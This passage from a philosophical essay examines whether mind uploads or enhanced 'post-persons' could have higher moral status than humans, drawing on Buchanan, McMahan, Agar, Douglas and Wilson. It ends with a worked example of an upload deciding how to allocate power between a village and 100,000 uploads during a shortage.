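The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued against the idea that enhanced people would have a higher moral status in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as a threshold, which someone meets if she can act on reasons, hold others to account and answer for what she does. All persons have the same status, so a logician has no stronger right to life than someone who reasons badly. If you improve a person's reasoning, she is still a person, with the same status as before. In *Still unconvinced, but still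 tentative* (2011), Buchanan says his view depends on assuming that moral status has a threshold and that the best account of it is a Kantian one based on respect.

An unmodified upload has the same mental capacities as the person she was copied from. If status depends on such capacities, she is our equal, whatever she runs on. Humans then have no excuse for treating her as property, nor does she have one for looking down on humans. Only uploads who had changed themselves a great deal could claim to outrank us, but *Weak transhumanism* mentions an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower someone's moral status. On Buchanan's account, an upload who gave up her ability to answer for her conduct, perhaps to reduce the computing she needed, would no longer be a person.

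McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, doubts that ours is the highest threshold. He points out that few people think killing an innocent person is always wrong, since most would allow it to prevent enough murders, say 1,000. He finds it plausible that killing one ordinary person could be justified to save only 900 or 950 "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed any animal's. It might take 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary lives to justify killing one supra-person. On these figures, a supra-person would count for 1.05 to 2 times as much as one of us, which would matter only in rare emergencies.

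McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our existing abilities wouldn't raise anyone's moral status, but new kinds of ability might. One of his examples is the ability to experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. Uploads might manage this more easily than brains could, since software can share its contents. Uploads with this ability would feel what they did to embodied humans, so we might have less to fear from them than from ordinary uploads, even though they might have higher moral status.

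The belief that there is only one threshold, with all of us above it and all animals below, strikes McMahan as "too congenial to be true". An upload who discovered a second threshold just below her own abilities should be equally suspicious of it.

### Agar's argument against creating higher beings

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, thinks that higher beings, which he calls post-persons, are possible and that we would be wrong to create them. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

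1. Moral status depends on mental capacities, and those capacities have no upper limit.
2. We already know of three levels of status, those of rocks, sentient animals and persons.
3. So there is probably at least one level above persons.
4. Beings with a higher status may sacrifice those with a lower status for important benefits.
5. So if we create post-persons, they may sacrifice us, and they probably won't compensate us.
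6. We have no duty to create them.
7. So we shouldn't.

The first step has to explain why people have equal status even though they differ so much in intelligence. Agar compares status to classes at a language school. Students in the intermediate Spanish class vary a good deal, but someone who improves enough moves up to the advanced class. In the same way, all humans could share one level of status despite their differences, without that level being the highest.

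Nobody has been able to say what would qualify a being for the next level. Agar expects this, because anyone who fully understood the new kind of reasoning would already be capable of it. He thinks we should trust sincere and much cleverer minds to tell us whether the level exists, just as he trusts mathematicians that 0.999… equals 1, even though it seems absurd to him. Unlike mathematicians, though, post-persons would benefit from being believed, because they would gain the right to use us.

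The post-persons Agar describes never do anything wrong. They might experiment on embodied humans to cure their own diseases, as we experiment on monkeys, and they would be justified in doing so. We would have a complaint only against whoever created the post-persons.

The argument depends heavily on step 4. We don't let doctors kill one person in an experiment that would benefit others, and Agar considers two explanations. The first is that persons may be protected because they can reason about what to do, so they would keep that protection even if post-persons existed. The second is that they may be protected because nobody ranks above them, so they would lose it once post-persons existed. Agar prefers the second explanation because we feed carrots to rabbits and experiment on monkeys to help people. But a monkey isn't a person in Buchanan's sense, so the first explanation also allows the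 experiment, and the examples give no reason to prefer either one.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea of post-persons but rejects the conclusion that creating them would be wrong. He imagines a world with all of today's animals but no people, and a godlike observer who can add people. Adding them would make the animals' lives worse, but it isn't clear that the observer should refrain, since many of the people would have rich lives. He also says that existing persons would benefit if they became post-persons. This applies directly to an upload who enhances herself and may justify what she does, but it does little to reassure the humans who stay as they are.

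### The comparison with animals

Both sides use our treatment of animals as evidence. Agar thinks much of it is justified and infers from it what post-persons could justifiably do to us. McMahan thinks much of it is wrong. He writes that Americans slaughter billions of animals a year for a trivial difference in how much they enjoy their meals. Douglas points out that such mistreatment undermines Agar's comparison. Monkeys may well be worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat monkeys, and Agar's post-persons never mistreat anybody. We would need to know how monkeys would fare among people who always treated them as they should.

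The way humans treat animals in farms and laboratories is better evidence of how powerful beings behave than of how they ought to behave. A morally serious upload might regard that treatment as a mistake to avoid.

The philosopher David DeGrazia argued that post-persons would have as much reason to rank themselves above us as we have to rank ourselves above animals. Wilson (2012), in *Persons, post-persons and thresholds*, objects that this already assumes that Buchanan is wrong about the equality of persons. Embodied humans can object to a plan, propose different terms and keep a promise, which no animal can do, and we wouldn't lose these abilities if somebody else became cleverer. A mind far beyond ours might take our signature on a treaty no more seriously than we take a six-year-old's, but we don't think that children's limited competence permits adults to experiment on them.

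Uploads would also remember being human, while no human remembers being a monkey. An upload who considered experimenting on a man would know from her own past what he was afraid of. This wouldn't apply to minds that had never had a body, or to an upload who had deleted those memories.

People with severe cognitive disabilities may offer a closer comparison. McMahan observes that most people would kill a chimpanzee if its organs could save a human life. Nobody proposes killing a disabled human for this purpose, even one whose mental capacities are no greater than the chimpanzee's. If uploads kept this attitude, they would protect embodied humans as fellow members of the human family, however far our mental capacities fell behind theirs.

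But McMahan thinks nobody has yet shown how the two beliefs fit together. An upload who insisted on consistency could resolve the conflict by treating chimpanzees much better, or by deciding that family membership doesn't count, in which case that membership wouldn't protect us. Societies have also often neglected and abused disabled people, as McMahan acknowledges, so the attitude isn't completely reliable even among humans.

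### Choosing between the village and the uploads

An upload in charge of the power station in the earlier example might have to decide who gets electricity during a shortage. The right choice depends largely on how long the shortage lasts, because an upload can wait as a saved file but a villager can't.

If the 100,000 uploads are paused for a week, they lose at most about 1,900 years of life between them. If the 1,000 villagers die, and each would have lived another 40 years, they lose 40,000 years. A utilitarian should therefore pause the uploads for a week. But after about five months the uploads' loss would be greater than the villagers', and she should switch the power back.

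| What the upload believes | Who gets the power in a week-long shortage | Who gets the power in a permanent shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Only total well-being matters | The village | The uploads |
| Only people who already exist matter | The village | The uploads, if they already exist |
| All persons deserve equal respect | The village | Whoever owns the station may keep it |
| Enhanced uploads have a higher status | Probably the village | The uploads, if they are enhanced |
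| Justice is what the parties would agree to | Whoever the agreement favours | Probably the stronger side |
| People may favour their own community | Probably the village | The community she belongs to |

Equal respect protects the villagers from theft more than from neglect. Shulman and Bostrom note that theories based on duties and rights often hold that giving away your own possessions is admirable but optional, while taking other people's is forbidden. If the villagers own the station, the uploads would not be allowed to seize it, even to save 100 times as many lives. If the uploads own it, they may be entitled to keep it. If nobody owns it, people who believe in equal respect disagree about whether to save the larger group or draw lots.

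Moral theories based on agreement would serve humans well while uploads still needed them. Shulman and Bostrom warn that such theories come close to "might makes right", and humans who relied on one when they were strong would have little basis for objecting to it later.

An upload who favours her own community has to decide which community that is. Shulman and Bostrom point out that states already spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, but they warn that people have used similar reasoning to defend racial oppression. An uploaded doctor who still treats patients in a village may feel closer to them than to a million strangers in another data centre. A copy of her who has spent three centuries among uploads could use the same principle to justify leaving the villagers without power.
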